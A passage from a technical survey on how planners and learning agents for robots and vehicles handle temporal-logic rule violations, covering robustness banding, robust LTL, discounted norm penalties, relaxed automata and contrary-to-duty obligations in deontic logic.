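Robustness scores can take any value in a range, so no weighted sum can reproduce a strict ranking of rules unless the planner rounds the scores first. Halder and colleagues round them into bands. For each rule, band 0 is exact compliance, and the designer divides the possible violations into bands of any width, numbered from 1 upwards. For example, exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h makes little practical difference, so the two can share a band, while 10 km/h over belongs in a higher one.

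The planner then writes the band numbers side by side in binary, with the most important rule first. In the example with the broken-down vehicle, the rules are to avoid collisions, to make progress and to stay in the lane. Their highest bands are 1, 6 and 3, so they need one, three and two binary digits:

| Path | Bands (collision, progress, lane) | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
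| Passes and stays out of the lane | 0, 1, 2 | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but stays out of the lane | 0, 1, 3 | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane with little progress | 0, 5, 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Stays in the lane and collides | 1, 4, 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

The planner picks the plan with the lowest score. The paper calls this method bit-shifting, since multiplying by a power of two moves a binary number to the left. Like the place values used earlier, it turns a strict order into a weighted sum, but it gives each rule only as many digits as it needs. In the traffic tests, the planner treated the top two of its 12 rules as either kept or broken and sorted violations of each of the other ten into 31 bands. That takes 52 binary digits, just within the range where standard double-precision arithmetic is exact.

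Rounding can change which path wins when two paths fall into the same band on the first rule where they differ. The lower rules then determine the order, which may stay the same, become a tie or reverse. If the paths fall into different bands on that first rule, their order stays the same. In the example, the third path makes slightly more progress than the second, so comparing the exact violations would rank it higher. But both shortfalls lie in the band from 5 to 7, so the second path wins on the lane rule.

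Reversals like this are partly intended, since they stop a trivial difference on a high-priority rule from deciding the comparison. But the oversensitivity remains at the edges of the bands. If there is an edge at 3, violations of 2.999 and 3.001 fall in different bands, and that difference again outweighs all the lower rules. Zero is an edge too, so touching a line for an instant still counts as worse than any violation of a lower rule.

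To measure how much rounding worsens the solution, the researchers used a problem simple enough to solve exactly. A point moves along a line under eight ranked rules, one for each time step, which alternately require it to be below or above some threshold. In one case, with five bands per rule for violations of up to about 10, the rounded solution broke the second rule more than necessary, which let it keep the third rule when the exact solution could not. The excess violation averaged 0.9 per rule. Over 10,000 cases with random thresholds, the average excess fell as the total number of bands rose from 8 to 160. With few bands, giving more of them to the higher-ranked rules worked better in the case they examined in detail, but from about 40 bands upwards an even split did better.

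The planner tries random changes to steering and acceleration, moves towards those with low scores, and gradually makes the changes smaller. On the simple problem, its scores averaged 0.26% above the best possible, compared with 4.13% for the version the team started from. These percentages mostly reflect the highest rule that has to be broken, because it dominates the combined number. The planner scored at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74.2% to 93.1% of the 1,750 traffic scenarios, depending on the solver.

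### Averages, weights and preferred paths

Many variants of STL replace the minimum with some kind of mean so that every bad step affects the score. Halder and colleagues object that this also blends unrelated requirements. If a run breaks one requirement by 100 and barely satisfies another, with a score of 0.1, the mean they tested gives −50. If the run satisfied nine other requirements instead of one, the same formula would give −10.

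This objection applies to averaging across requirements, not over time. A designer could average over the steps within each requirement and still take the minimum across requirements. Unlike a total, an average over time has a weakness when runs differ in length, since the delivery robot could improve its average by walking up and down a dry corridor before it reaches the goal.

Weighted versions of STL let the designer mark some parts of a formula as more important than others. If the score is still a minimum, weights can change which violation determines it, but the other violations still have no effect. Suppose the robot is in 4 cm of water and speeding by 3 km/h, and speeding has a weight of 2. The weighted scores are −4 and −6, so slowing down now improves the robot's overall score, but getting out of the water does not. Related work on partial satisfaction gives a run credit for the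 parts of a formula that it keeps. Like splitting one rule into several, this helps an agent that can still keep some of the parts, but the agent can earn no more credit for a part it has already broken for good.

Grover and colleagues also argue that the same shortfall can matter more in one place than another. In a narrow passage with 50 cm to spare, being 40 cm off the intended path is close to a collision, while in a wide corridor it is normal. Their logic grades a run by how close it stays to a preferred path, with an allowed spread that can vary along the way. The preferred path can be the average of recorded human movements, and the spread can be their deviation around that average. They present the logic as a better way to write down preferences and leave minimum-violation planning to others, so they do not test whether it brings a robot back after it strays badly from the path.

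### Five values for "always"

STL needs measured quantities. Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, introduced, works with ordinary propositions and does not ask the designer for any numbers. It applies to infinite runs, such as those of a robot that patrols a building indefinitely, and grades them by how often they break the rule. The value of "always *p*" is a list of four ordinary verdicts, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

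$$(\text{always } p,\;\; \text{eventually always } p,\;\; \text{always eventually } p,\;\; \text{eventually } p).$$

Each of these implies the next, so only five combinations are possible. With "dry" for *p*, they are, from best to worst:

| Value | What the patrol robot does |
|---|---|
| 1111 | is always dry |
| 0111 | is wet at finitely many steps and dry from then on |
| 0011 | keeps getting wet and keeps getting dry, forever |
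| 0001 | is dry at finitely many steps and wet from then on |
| 0000 | is never dry |

*Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) describes the four kinds of violation as happening finitely often, infinitely often, almost always and always.

One wet step and a million wet steps both give 0111. To defend this, Tabuada and Neider first treat "always *p*" as a question about how many times *p* holds. The order of the steps should then make no difference, so all the wet steps can be moved to the beginning of the run. Formulas built with only "always" and "eventually" are also stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating a step in place never changes whether they are true, so a million wet steps in a row are equivalent to one. Tabuada and Neider wanted a semantics limited to distinctions that these formulas can already express, and the exact number of violations is not among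 them. (The full version of robust LTL includes the "next" operator, which can count up to a fixed number, but "always" keeps its five values there.) *Being correct is not enough* (2021) justifies the same values differently, by weakening "at every step" to "from some step on", then "again and again", then "at some step".

Robust LTL is mainly meant for rules with an assumption, such as "if the drains always work, the robot is always dry". Ordinary LTL counts this rule as kept as soon as a drain fails once, whatever the robot does afterwards. In robust LTL, the rule has the full value only if the second part has at least the value of the first, so if the drains fail only finitely often, the robot may be wet only finitely often. This gives some guidance after something has gone wrong, although here the surroundings failed first.

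The guidance has no deadline. After its first wet step, the patrol robot can no longer get 1111, but it can still get 0111 by leaving the water at some point and staying out, even if it wades for a year first. If the delivery robot waits at its dry goal forever after arriving, it gets 0111 whether it goes straight on or takes the detour. Rules of the form "eventually *p*" have only two values, since *p* either happens or never does.

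### Relaxed rules and quality operators

*Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu, 2019) uses nearly the same scale, with the two lowest values merged, to build controllers that must cope with anything their surroundings do. The controller always keeps the hard rules and relaxes the soft ones as little as possible. In one example, a restaurant robot must keep serving the VIP area, but the key is in a staff office that it should never enter. The method ranks entering the office once above entering it repeatedly. With several soft rules, it counts how many reach each level and compares the counts in lexicographic order, starting with the weakest level. If two tables both need immediate service, serving each promptly again and again gives (2, 0, 0), which ranks above always putting the first table ahead, which gives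 (1, 1, 1). Starting with the strictest level would reverse the result. To tell the levels apart, the construction redirects every transition that would enter the rejecting sink to the initial state, so it can also detect later violations. Designers can add other levels, such as "dry from the fourth step on", which would give a wading robot the deadline that robust LTL lacks.

In *Formally Reasoning About Quality*, Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) let a formula take values between 0 and 1 and add operators that scale or average the values of its parts. For example, a designer can require a scheduler to grant each request at once and keep the grant for two steps, with a weight of 3/4 on the first step. Doing both every time scores 1, granting only in the first step scores 3/4, and granting only in the second scores 1/4. "Always" is still a minimum over steps, so the worst-handled request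 sets the score however well the others are handled, and "always not *wet*" scores 0 from the first wet step on. The discounting operators that the same three researchers studied in *Discounting in LTL* (2014) are more useful for an agent in trouble. They give "eventually" a lower value the longer it takes. Suppose the robot's rule is "whenever *wet*, eventually dry", and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. The detour takes the robot out of the water in one step and scores 0.9, while going straight on takes two steps and scores 0.81. The second puddle again has no effect, because the robot gets out of it faster than it got out of the first. Almagor and colleagues also prove that if the language has both discounting and averaging, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system reaches a required value.

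If the score covers the whole run, including the first violation, these are the ways in which it can still change:

| Semantics | Can the value still change after a first violation? | Through what behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Space robustness | only downwards | a violation larger than the worst so far |
| Duration-only robustness | only downwards | an unbroken violation longer than the longest so far |
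| Size and duration combined | only downwards | prolonging or worsening a violation until it exceeds the worst so far |
| Weighted STL with a minimum | only downwards | a violation whose weighted size exceeds the worst so far |
| Total violation | only downwards | every further bad step |
| Average violation | in both directions | further bad steps lower it, and extra good steps raise it |
| Robust LTL | yes, but no finite stretch settles it | stopping for good, or breaking the rule again and again forever |
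| Maximum realizability | as in robust LTL, or at levels the designer adds | stopping for good, or meeting a deadline the designer has set |
| Quality operators, "always not *wet*" | no | none |
| Quality operators, "whenever *wet*, eventually dry" with discounting | only downwards | taking longer to get out of the water than ever before |

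## What changes when the outcomes of actions are uncertain?

Most of the planners described so far deal with moves whose outcomes are certain, so they can choose a whole run in advance and calculate its cost. A robot whose wheels may slip can only choose its next action, and it has to compare actions by the violations they are likely to lead to. This makes some of the costs described earlier a problem, because they can't be calculated until the run has ended.

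### Excusing a step before the run is over

Suppose the rule is "after *a*, never *b*", and *a* has just happened. The run will continue with either three steps of *b* or three steps of *c*, with equal chance. A run's level of unsafety is the smallest number of steps that must be erased for it to satisfy the rule. The level is 1 for *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, because erasing *a* is enough. The run *a*, *c*, *c*, *c* already satisfies the rule, so its level is 0. The average level of unsafety is therefore 0.5.

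An agent that has to decide at *a* cannot do this well. It can suspend the rule for that step, which means paying 1 to have the automaton ignore *a*, and then any later *b* is harmless. Or it can keep the rule in force and pay 1 for each *b*:

| Method | Cost if *b* *b* *b* follows | Cost if *c* *c* *c* follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse in hindsight | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Suspend the rule at *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
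| Keep the rule and pay for each *b* | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Hindsight is cheaper because it erases *a* only in the runs where that turns out to be worthwhile. This is an instance of a general inequality. If $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are the uncertain costs of different ways to excuse a run, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i X_i\big] \le \min_i \mathbb{E}[X_i].$$

The agent's best choice here is to suspend the rule at *a*. If the chance of *b* *b* *b* were below one third, it would do better to keep the rule.

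With more memory, a designer can still turn the hindsight cost into a reward. A program can track the lowest cost of reaching each automaton state so far and penalize the agent whenever the lowest cost of an acceptable run rises. In the run *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, the first *b* raises that lowest cost from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing because erasing *a* already covers them. The agent's average penalty is then exactly 0.5, but after the first *b* the agent has no reason to avoid another, as happened with the one-off flood alarm.

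### Norms that the agent can suspend

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, make the decision whether to erase a step part of the run. They wanted to infer an agent's rule from its behavior, which requires a measure of how well a policy follows a candidate rule. For a finished run, their violation cost is the level of unsafety, except that erasing step $t$ costs $\gamma^t$ instead of 1.

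For a policy, they add two actions. "Keep" lets the automaton read the new situation as usual. "Suspend" leaves the automaton where it is and costs 1. The violation cost of a policy $\pi$ is then a value function, which counts expected costs instead of rewards:

$$V(s,q) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s,q) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min\big\{\,1 + \gamma V(s',q),\;\; \gamma V(s',q')\,\big\}.$$

Here $q'$ is the state the automaton moves to if it reads the labels of $s'$. The first term in the minimum is the cost of suspending the rule, and the second is the cost of keeping it. Because the minimum is inside the sum over next states, the agent sees $s'$ before it decides whether to suspend the rule there, but not what comes later. In the example with *a* and *b*, this gives a cost of about 1 when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Kasenberg and Scheutz introduce the value function as a natural extension of the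 cost for finished runs, but it can be higher than the average of those costs, as it is in this example.

States from which the automaton can never accept have a fixed cost of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum for any run. Without this penalty, the agent would always choose "keep", let the automaton enter its sink state and incur no cost.

In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, the rule a search program inferred depended on whether the penalty applied to what happened or to what the agent chose. The agent has to follow the rule "always *good*", but its only useful action, trying, leads to the good state 1% of the time, so even an agent that always tries breaks the rule nearly all the time. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the program three demonstrations of ten steps each and ran it 20 times. When the program scored the situations that had occurred, 18 of the runs returned "always false", a rule no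 agent can keep, because it scored the same as the correct one. When the program scored the expected violation of the agent's actions, it found the correct rule in all 20 runs.

A second test used a vacuum cleaner with a limited battery. The search never recovered the exact formula behind the demonstrations, but it found simpler ones that lead to the same behaviour, such as "always *room clean*". Scoring by actions took about nine hours on average, even though the model had only 77 states.

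### A vacuum cleaner with four norms

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) uses the same two actions for planning. Each norm is a temporal-logic rule with a weight, and suspending it for a step adds that weight, again discounted, to a total. The planner finds a policy that minimises the expected total.

Their simulated robot cleans two rooms while a person wanders between them and makes messes. Keeping the rooms clean has a weight of 1, not talking to someone who is already talking has 5, avoiding damage to the robot has 200, and preventing injury to people has 40,000. The discount factor is 0.99. With only the cleaning norm, the robot can't comply, since the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It cleans for as long as it can and then recharges, because a flat battery would mean suspending the norm forever. The other scenarios set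 norms against each other:

| Situation | Costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | waiting 2.97, vacuuming 200 | waits, and cleans the other room if it gets dirty |
| Broken glass that could injure the person | ignoring it for one step at least 5,001, vacuuming 200 | vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage |
| Broken glass, and the robot can interrupt the person's phone call with a warning | warning and leaving the glass 103.96, vacuuming 200 | warns the person and leaves the glass |

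These are sensible choices, but there are only four scenarios, and Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand. The planner also needs all the transition probabilities as input, and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

In this version, the agent chooses "keep" or "suspend" together with its ordinary action, before it sees where the action leads. This makes the planner very cautious. If the robot keeps the rule "always not *wet*" and then skids, the automaton enters its sink, which carries a penalty of 100 when there is one norm of weight 1. A 1% risk of skidding therefore counts about as much as a wet step that is certain to happen.

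Once the robot is moving, however, it can revise its account of the past. At every step it decides again which norms to treat as suspended at which past steps, minimizing the total of past and expected future penalties. If it has skidded, it can suspend the rule for that step after the fact, which adds a penalty of 1 and returns the automaton to "kept so far". The next wet step then adds another 1, so the robot has a reason to get out of the water. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that their agents respond well to "unlucky" transitions, and this ability to revise the past makes that possible.

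Letting the robot revise which past steps it suspends the rule for also brings back the weakness of hindsight. Under the rule about the one-off flood alarm, suppose the robot skids into a puddle one step after the alarm. If it can step straight out, the penalty is 0.99 for suspending the rule at the wet step and 1 for suspending it at the alarm, so the robot suspends it at the wet step and leaves the water. If getting out takes one more wet step, suspending the rule for both wet steps carries a penalty of 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97. The robot then suspends the rule at the alarm instead, and can stay in the water indefinitely with no further penalty.

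### Later violations cost less

Kasenberg and Scheutz discount violations so that the total stays finite even when an agent has to break a norm forever. But discounting makes a violation count less the longer the agent puts it off. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a wet step adds 1 to the total if it happens now and 0.35 if it happens ten steps from now.

Suppose the delivery robot can either cross two wet steps now or wait on dry floor for five steps and then cross three. The costs are

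$$1 + 0.9 = 1.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) \approx 1.6,$$

so it waits and gets wet three times. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the costs are 1.99 and about 2.82, and it crosses now. If the robot has to cross a single wet step to reach its goal, each step of waiting multiplies the cost by $\gamma$. Unless something rewards it for arriving, it will never set off.

Discounting also limits the total penalty for a permanent violation to $w/(1-\gamma)$, where $w$ is the norm's weight. In the phone-call scenario, leaving the glass on the floor forever contributes 100 of the 103.96 total for warning the person. If $\gamma$ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, it would contribute 200, and the total would be about 204. The robot would then vacuum up the glass and damage itself, even though the norms and weights were the same.

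Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. They mention two alternatives: planning for a fixed number of steps, which is similarly short-sighted, and minimising the average violation per step, which ignores any violation that eventually stops.

### Making an impossible task a soft constraint

*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the average violation. It considers robots with endless tasks, such as repeatedly visiting two bases while avoiding obstacles. If obstacles surround one base, every policy has zero probability of satisfying the formula, so maximising that probability doesn't help choose between policies.

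The solution is a relaxed product MDP. In an ordinary product, the automaton reads the propositions that are true, but in the relaxed product the agent chooses what the automaton reads as well as what to do. The penalty for a transition is based on a distance, which is the smallest number of propositions that would have to change for the automaton to make that move. If the robot is in an empty cell and has the automaton read "Base 1", one proposition is wrong, so the distance is 1. This is essentially the sum version of replacing steps, with a penalty of 1 for every proposition, except that the agent makes the replacements as it goes.

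Cai and colleagues prove that the relaxed product always contains a set of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the automaton's acceptance condition. The planner can therefore always aim for such a set, even if the task is impossible. The relaxed product also gives the planner some guidance after an accident. If a robot skids into water, the automaton can advance as if the robot were dry, which adds a violation distance of 1 for each wet step.

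Averaging removes much of that guidance. A robot that wades for a thousand steps and then stays dry forever has an average violation of zero, the same as one that never gets wet. Only violations that keep happening affect the average, much as in robust LTL.

The planner then multiplies the cost of each of the robot's actions by $e^{\beta c}$, where $c$ is the violation cost of the step. A large $\beta$ does not guarantee in general that reducing average violation comes first, although the paper states that it does. With $\beta = 2$, a violation of 2 multiplies an action's cost by about 55, while a violation of 1 multiplies it by about 7. The planner will therefore prefer a repeating route with three violations of 1 to an otherwise identical route with a single violation of 2, even though the first route has a higher average violation. Increasing $\beta$ strengthens this preference.

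### Learning with a violation penalty

In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (2021), Cai, Xiao and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot knows the transition probabilities. It learns by Q-learning on the relaxed product, with the reward

$$R = \Lambda - \beta\, c,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a fixed positive reward in accepting states and zero elsewhere, and $c$ is the violation cost of the transition. The violation costs are now discounted along with everything else. The automaton also tracks which parts of a repeating task remain in the current round, so the robot can earn rewards along the way. The researchers prove that if $\Lambda$ is large enough compared with the penalties, and $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy satisfies the acceptance condition of the relaxed product. This doesn't mean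 that it satisfies the original rule, because the robot may have paid for the automaton to read something false.

The method was tested on a 5-by-5 grid, where each movement had a 90% chance of working as intended. The robot had to keep visiting three bases and a supply station while avoiding obstacles, and cells around the second base might contain obstacles. The robot visited the second base when the risk was low and skipped it when the risk was high.

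The risk-taking arises because driving into an obstacle carries the same basic penalty as treating an unvisited base as visited, since each involves one proposition. The printed definition also multiplies the violation by the probability of the labels, although the transition probabilities already include it. An obstacle that is present half the time therefore seems to count for a quarter as much as one that is always there. Cai and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to rule out collisions should make obstacle avoidance a separate hard constraint and relax only the rest of the task.

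The other test used a simulated office, where the robot had to keep servicing six rooms and stay out of a seventh area. With two doors closed, it learned to service the remaining rooms. But even with every door open, no policy could guarantee that the robot would keep the rule forever, because each move had a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring region and one corridor was next to the forbidden area. If each round carries even a 1% risk of a mistake, the chance of having made none is below 1% after 500 rounds and tends to zero. A planner that maximises the probability of perfect compliance would therefore score a careful robot and a reckless one the same over an endless run.

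### Cars and drones that learn to drive

*Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cai, Mann and colleagues, 2022) extends this work to continuous movement, with neural networks that control a vehicle directly. The method drops the combined reward, because a deep-learning agent that must balance task progress against violation gives no dependable guarantee on either.

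The method determines what to violate before training starts. It grows a tree of random paths through the map, paired with the states of a relaxed automaton, and weights each edge by its length plus a large multiple of its violation. The best path shows which parts of the task to give up. The method then cuts this path wherever the automaton changes state and trains a separate controller for each piece.

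Each controller gets a negative reward for being inside an obstacle, a large positive reward $r_{++}$ for reaching the end of its piece, and a small one, $r_+$, whenever it gets closer to the end than before. It does not have to follow the planned path exactly, because it earns the small reward anywhere within a set distance of a waypoint. To stop it from collecting small rewards without finishing, the researchers show that it is enough to have

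$$r_{++} \ge r_+\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{\gamma^{\bar n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of waypoints and $\bar n$ is the most steps that a successful controller needs to arrive. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 50 waypoints and 200 steps, the large reward must be about three times the small one.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car and a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, among randomly placed obstacles. The car had to visit three regions and its starting point in order, again and again. The quadrotor had to keep visiting three regions in any order. In both cases, obstacles surrounded the second region. They compared their method with three other reward designs:

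| Reward design | What guides the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Combined reward | progress through the automaton and violation costs, as in the 2021 method |
| Straight-line distance | the remaining distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles |
| Undivided path | the same planned path, but with one controller for the whole task |
| New method | the planned path, with one controller for each piece |

The new method had better learning curves than the other three on both vehicles. When the researchers removed the obstacles around the second region, the vehicles completed the full task. They also tried longer tasks with 12 randomly placed regions.

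In these tests, the tasks are impossible from the start, and the planner can detect this from the map. The controllers never receive the violation cost itself. If a gust pushed the quadrotor into an obstacle, the negative reward would favor leaving, but if the gust pushed it through a region it should have visited later, the controller would not revise which parts of the task to give up.

### Ranking goals when the outcome is a gamble

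When outcomes are uncertain, the agent needs to know which risks are worth taking for a better goal, as well as how the goals rank. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds two operators to LTLf for this purpose. Ordered disjunction means "the first goal if possible, otherwise the second". Prioritized conjunction requires both of its parts and puts the quality of the first ahead of the quality of the second.

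Each run that satisfies the formula has a rank $k$, which is 1 for the best way to satisfy it, 2 for the next best and so on. If there are $m$ ways, the run's dissatisfaction score is $k/(m+1)$. A run that does not satisfy the formula scores 1. The planner minimises the expected score.

For example, suppose the robot should visit *b* if possible, and otherwise *a* or *c*. Visiting *b* scores 1/3, visiting only *a* or *c* scores 2/3, and visiting none of them scores 1. Now suppose the robot can either go to *a* safely or try for *b*, with a probability $p$ of getting there and otherwise falling into a hole on the way. The expected score for trying is

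$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,p + (1-p) = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\,p,$$

which is lower than 2/3 when $p$ is above one half. The user only said that *b* is better than *a*, but the equal spacing of the scores has also determined how much risk the robot will take to reach it. A user who only slightly prefers *b* might want it to take much less.

Li and colleagues tested this on an 8-by-8 grid with holes that trap the robot. Each move went as intended 80% of the time. The policy that ranked the three goals was more likely to reach *b* from most starting cells and less likely to reach *a* or *c* than a policy that treated the goals as equally good. Planning took no more than 0.1 seconds.

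In a second test, the robot also had to visit regions in a particular order, with fallbacks if the full order was impossible. When the researchers blocked access to *a*, the robot could not satisfy even the fallbacks from the upper left corner. A prioritized conjunction needs both parts, so every policy from there scored 1, regardless of how it did on the higher-ranked part.

The same applies to an agent that has broken a rule. If the delivery robot's formula is "never *wet*, or failing that, *wet* for at most one step", the robot still has a reason to take the detour after its first wet step. After a second wet step, every continuation scores 1, unless the designer has added another fallback.

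### What does the planner minimise?

These methods can disagree about the same choice. Suppose the delivery robot has two routes. The first starts with one wet step and is dry after that. The second is dry unless a door jams, which has a 10% chance. If the door jams, the robot will stand in water for 20 steps, starting ten steps from now.

| Quantity minimised | One wet step now | Door that may jam | Choice |
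|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any violation | 1 | 0.1 | door |
| Expected number of wet steps | 1 | 2 | wet step |
| Discounted wet steps, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.31 | door |
| Discounted wet steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 1 | 1.65 | wet step |
| Average per step over an endless run | 0 | 0 | either |

The probability of any violation is the right quantity to minimize if a single wet step would ruin the parcel. If each wet step does a little more damage, the expected number of wet steps is better. Neither measures how bad the worst case is, and a designer may care more about a 10% chance of 20 wet steps than the average of 2 suggests. A risk threshold, as in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, keeps tiny risks from determining every choice, but the designer has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore.

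Once the robot is wet, minimising the probability of any violation no longer helps it choose a route, but minimising the expected number of wet steps still leads it to take the driest way out. Minimising the discounted number does the same if $\gamma$ is close to 1, but with a lower $\gamma$ the robot may leave one puddle now and cross a longer one later.

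## Can costs express what an agent ought to do after a violation?

After its first wet step, all the delivery robot can do about its rule is take as few further wet steps as possible. People who break a rule often owe something different, such as an apology, a repair or a fine. Logicians have studied these obligations, called contrary-to-duty obligations, since the 1960s, and they ran into a difficulty that closely resembles the one an agent faces in the rejecting sink.

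### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements about Jones seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others.

Standard deontic logic, the best-known logic of obligation, writes $O\,x$ for "it ought to be that $x$". With $h$ for "Jones helps" and $t$ for "Jones tells them", the four sentences become

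$$O\,h, \qquad O(h \to t), \qquad \neg h \to O\,\neg t, \qquad \neg h.$$

The first two sentences imply $O\,t$, and the last two imply $O\,\neg t$. But by an axiom of the logic, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden, so four apparently consistent sentences produce a contradiction.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the quick repairs fail. Writing the third sentence as $O(\neg h \to \neg t)$ removes the contradiction, but that formula already follows from $O\,h$, so it adds nothing. Dropping the axiom leaves Jones with two opposite duties, and in this kind of logic one such conflict makes everything obligatory. In the article's own example, you promise to help a friend and have a duty to apologise if you break the promise. The formulas there also imply that you ought to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

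### Ranking the worlds that fall short

Standard deontic logic divides possible worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Jones helps his neighbours in every ideal world, so we can't use those worlds to work out what he should do if he stays at home. The non-ideal worlds all have the same status, much like runs that end in the sink.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. Any house that does have a dog must have a fence, and a house without a dog must not have a fence. A fence makes a house with a dog better, though still not ideal. To express this, a logic has to rank the non-ideal worlds.

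The paper does so with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, in which each preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. Having no dog is better than having one. With a dog, a fence is better than no fence, and without a dog, no fence is better. Chaining these comparisons gives a complete ranking, from best to worst:

1. no dog and no fence
2. no dog, but a fence
3. a dog and a fence
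4. a dog and no fence

The town never directly compared a needless fence with an unfenced dog, because those situations differ in two respects, but the chain still ranks the needless fence higher.

Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* credits Danielsson, van Fraassen, Hansson and Lewis with pioneering the use of such rankings for conditional obligations. In the approach surveyed in Parent's *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, "if $A$, then $B$ ought to be" is true when $B$ holds in the best worlds where $A$ is true. Jones helps and tells his neighbours in the best worlds overall, but he does not tell them in the best worlds where he stays at home. The two duties no longer contradict each other because they apply to different sets of worlds.

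A ranking of states can come from ranking rules by importance, as in a rulebook. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, van Benthem, Grossi and Liu study how a "betterness" ordering of states relates to a priority ordering of the properties that a law requires.

### Why one temporal formula is not enough

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld and colleagues show that LTL has the same problem with contrary-to-duty obligations. Their merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must surrender its goods to the bandits. With $d$ for "in danger" and $s$ for "surrenders the goods", the combined rule is

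$$\text{always } \neg d \quad\text{and}\quad \text{always } (d \to s).$$

If a run satisfies the first part, $d$ is false at every step, so "if $d$, then $s$" is true at every step. Every run that satisfies the first part therefore also satisfies the second, and the combined rule is equivalent to "always not $d$" alone. Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the automaton is in the sink whether or not the merchant surrenders any goods.

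Neufeld and colleagues also consider a more lenient standard, weak compliance, which accepts a run if the merchant makes the required amends for every duty it breaks. Weak compliance makes the first part of the rule redundant instead, since a merchant that always surrenders its goods can enter danger any number of times.

Neither standard works on the researchers' map, where the only way out of the merchant's home area leads through danger. Full compliance would keep the merchant at home. Under weak compliance, its most profitable route goes through a second dangerous area that it could have avoided. The researchers worked out these routes by hand. They wanted the merchant to surrender its goods in the first dangerous area and go around the second. They got this behavior from a separate program that reasons about the norms at each step and removes the actions that break them.

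Rewriting the formula would not help, because a formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that don't. The merchant needs three categories: staying out of danger, entering and making amends, and entering without making amends.

### A penalty for the offence and another for omitting amends

The designer can get three categories by keeping the two rules separate and giving each its own penalty, $p$ for entering danger and $q$ for failing to surrender the goods there:

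| What the merchant does | Penalty for danger | Penalty for keeping the goods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enters and surrenders the goods | $p$ | 0 | $p$ |
| Enters and keeps the goods | $p$ | $q$ | $p+q$ |

This order is right for any positive $p$ and $q$. It also gives the right conditional obligation, because the lowest-cost runs in which the merchant enters danger are those in which it surrenders the goods.

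Once the merchant is in danger, every continuation includes the penalty $p$, as with the robot in the sink, so $p$ cannot affect whether the merchant surrenders. Failing to make amends therefore needs its own penalty, $q$.

Neufeld (2023) writes in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the weighted-norm method Kasenberg and Scheutz used for their vacuum cleaner would not support contrary-to-duty obligations. But the method seems able to produce this ranking, because it gives each norm its own automaton and weight.

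Forrester's gentle-murder puzzle, published in 1984, is a harder test. You ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so in standard deontic logic a duty to kill gently entails a duty to kill. Weak compliance would allow any number of murders as long as they were gentle. With penalties, not killing has cost 0, killing gently has cost $p$, and killing brutally has cost $p+q$. These penalties give an agent who kills a reason to do it gently without giving anyone a reason to kill.

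Penalties can also distinguish amends from exceptions. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a rule that a cottage must have no fence, that any fence must be white, and that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. It is tempting to read the second part as another exception, so that white fences are allowed. They reject this reading because a white fence is better than one of another colour but still undesirable. In terms of penalties, an exception removes $p$, while making amends leaves it in place:

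| Fence | Inland | By the sea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| White | $p$ | 0 |
| Another colour | $p+q$ | 0 |

The last entry is 0 because, on their interpretation, a fence by the sea need not be white. Their programs use a related idea, in which a solver looks for the set of conclusions with the lowest total penalty.

### When are amends due?

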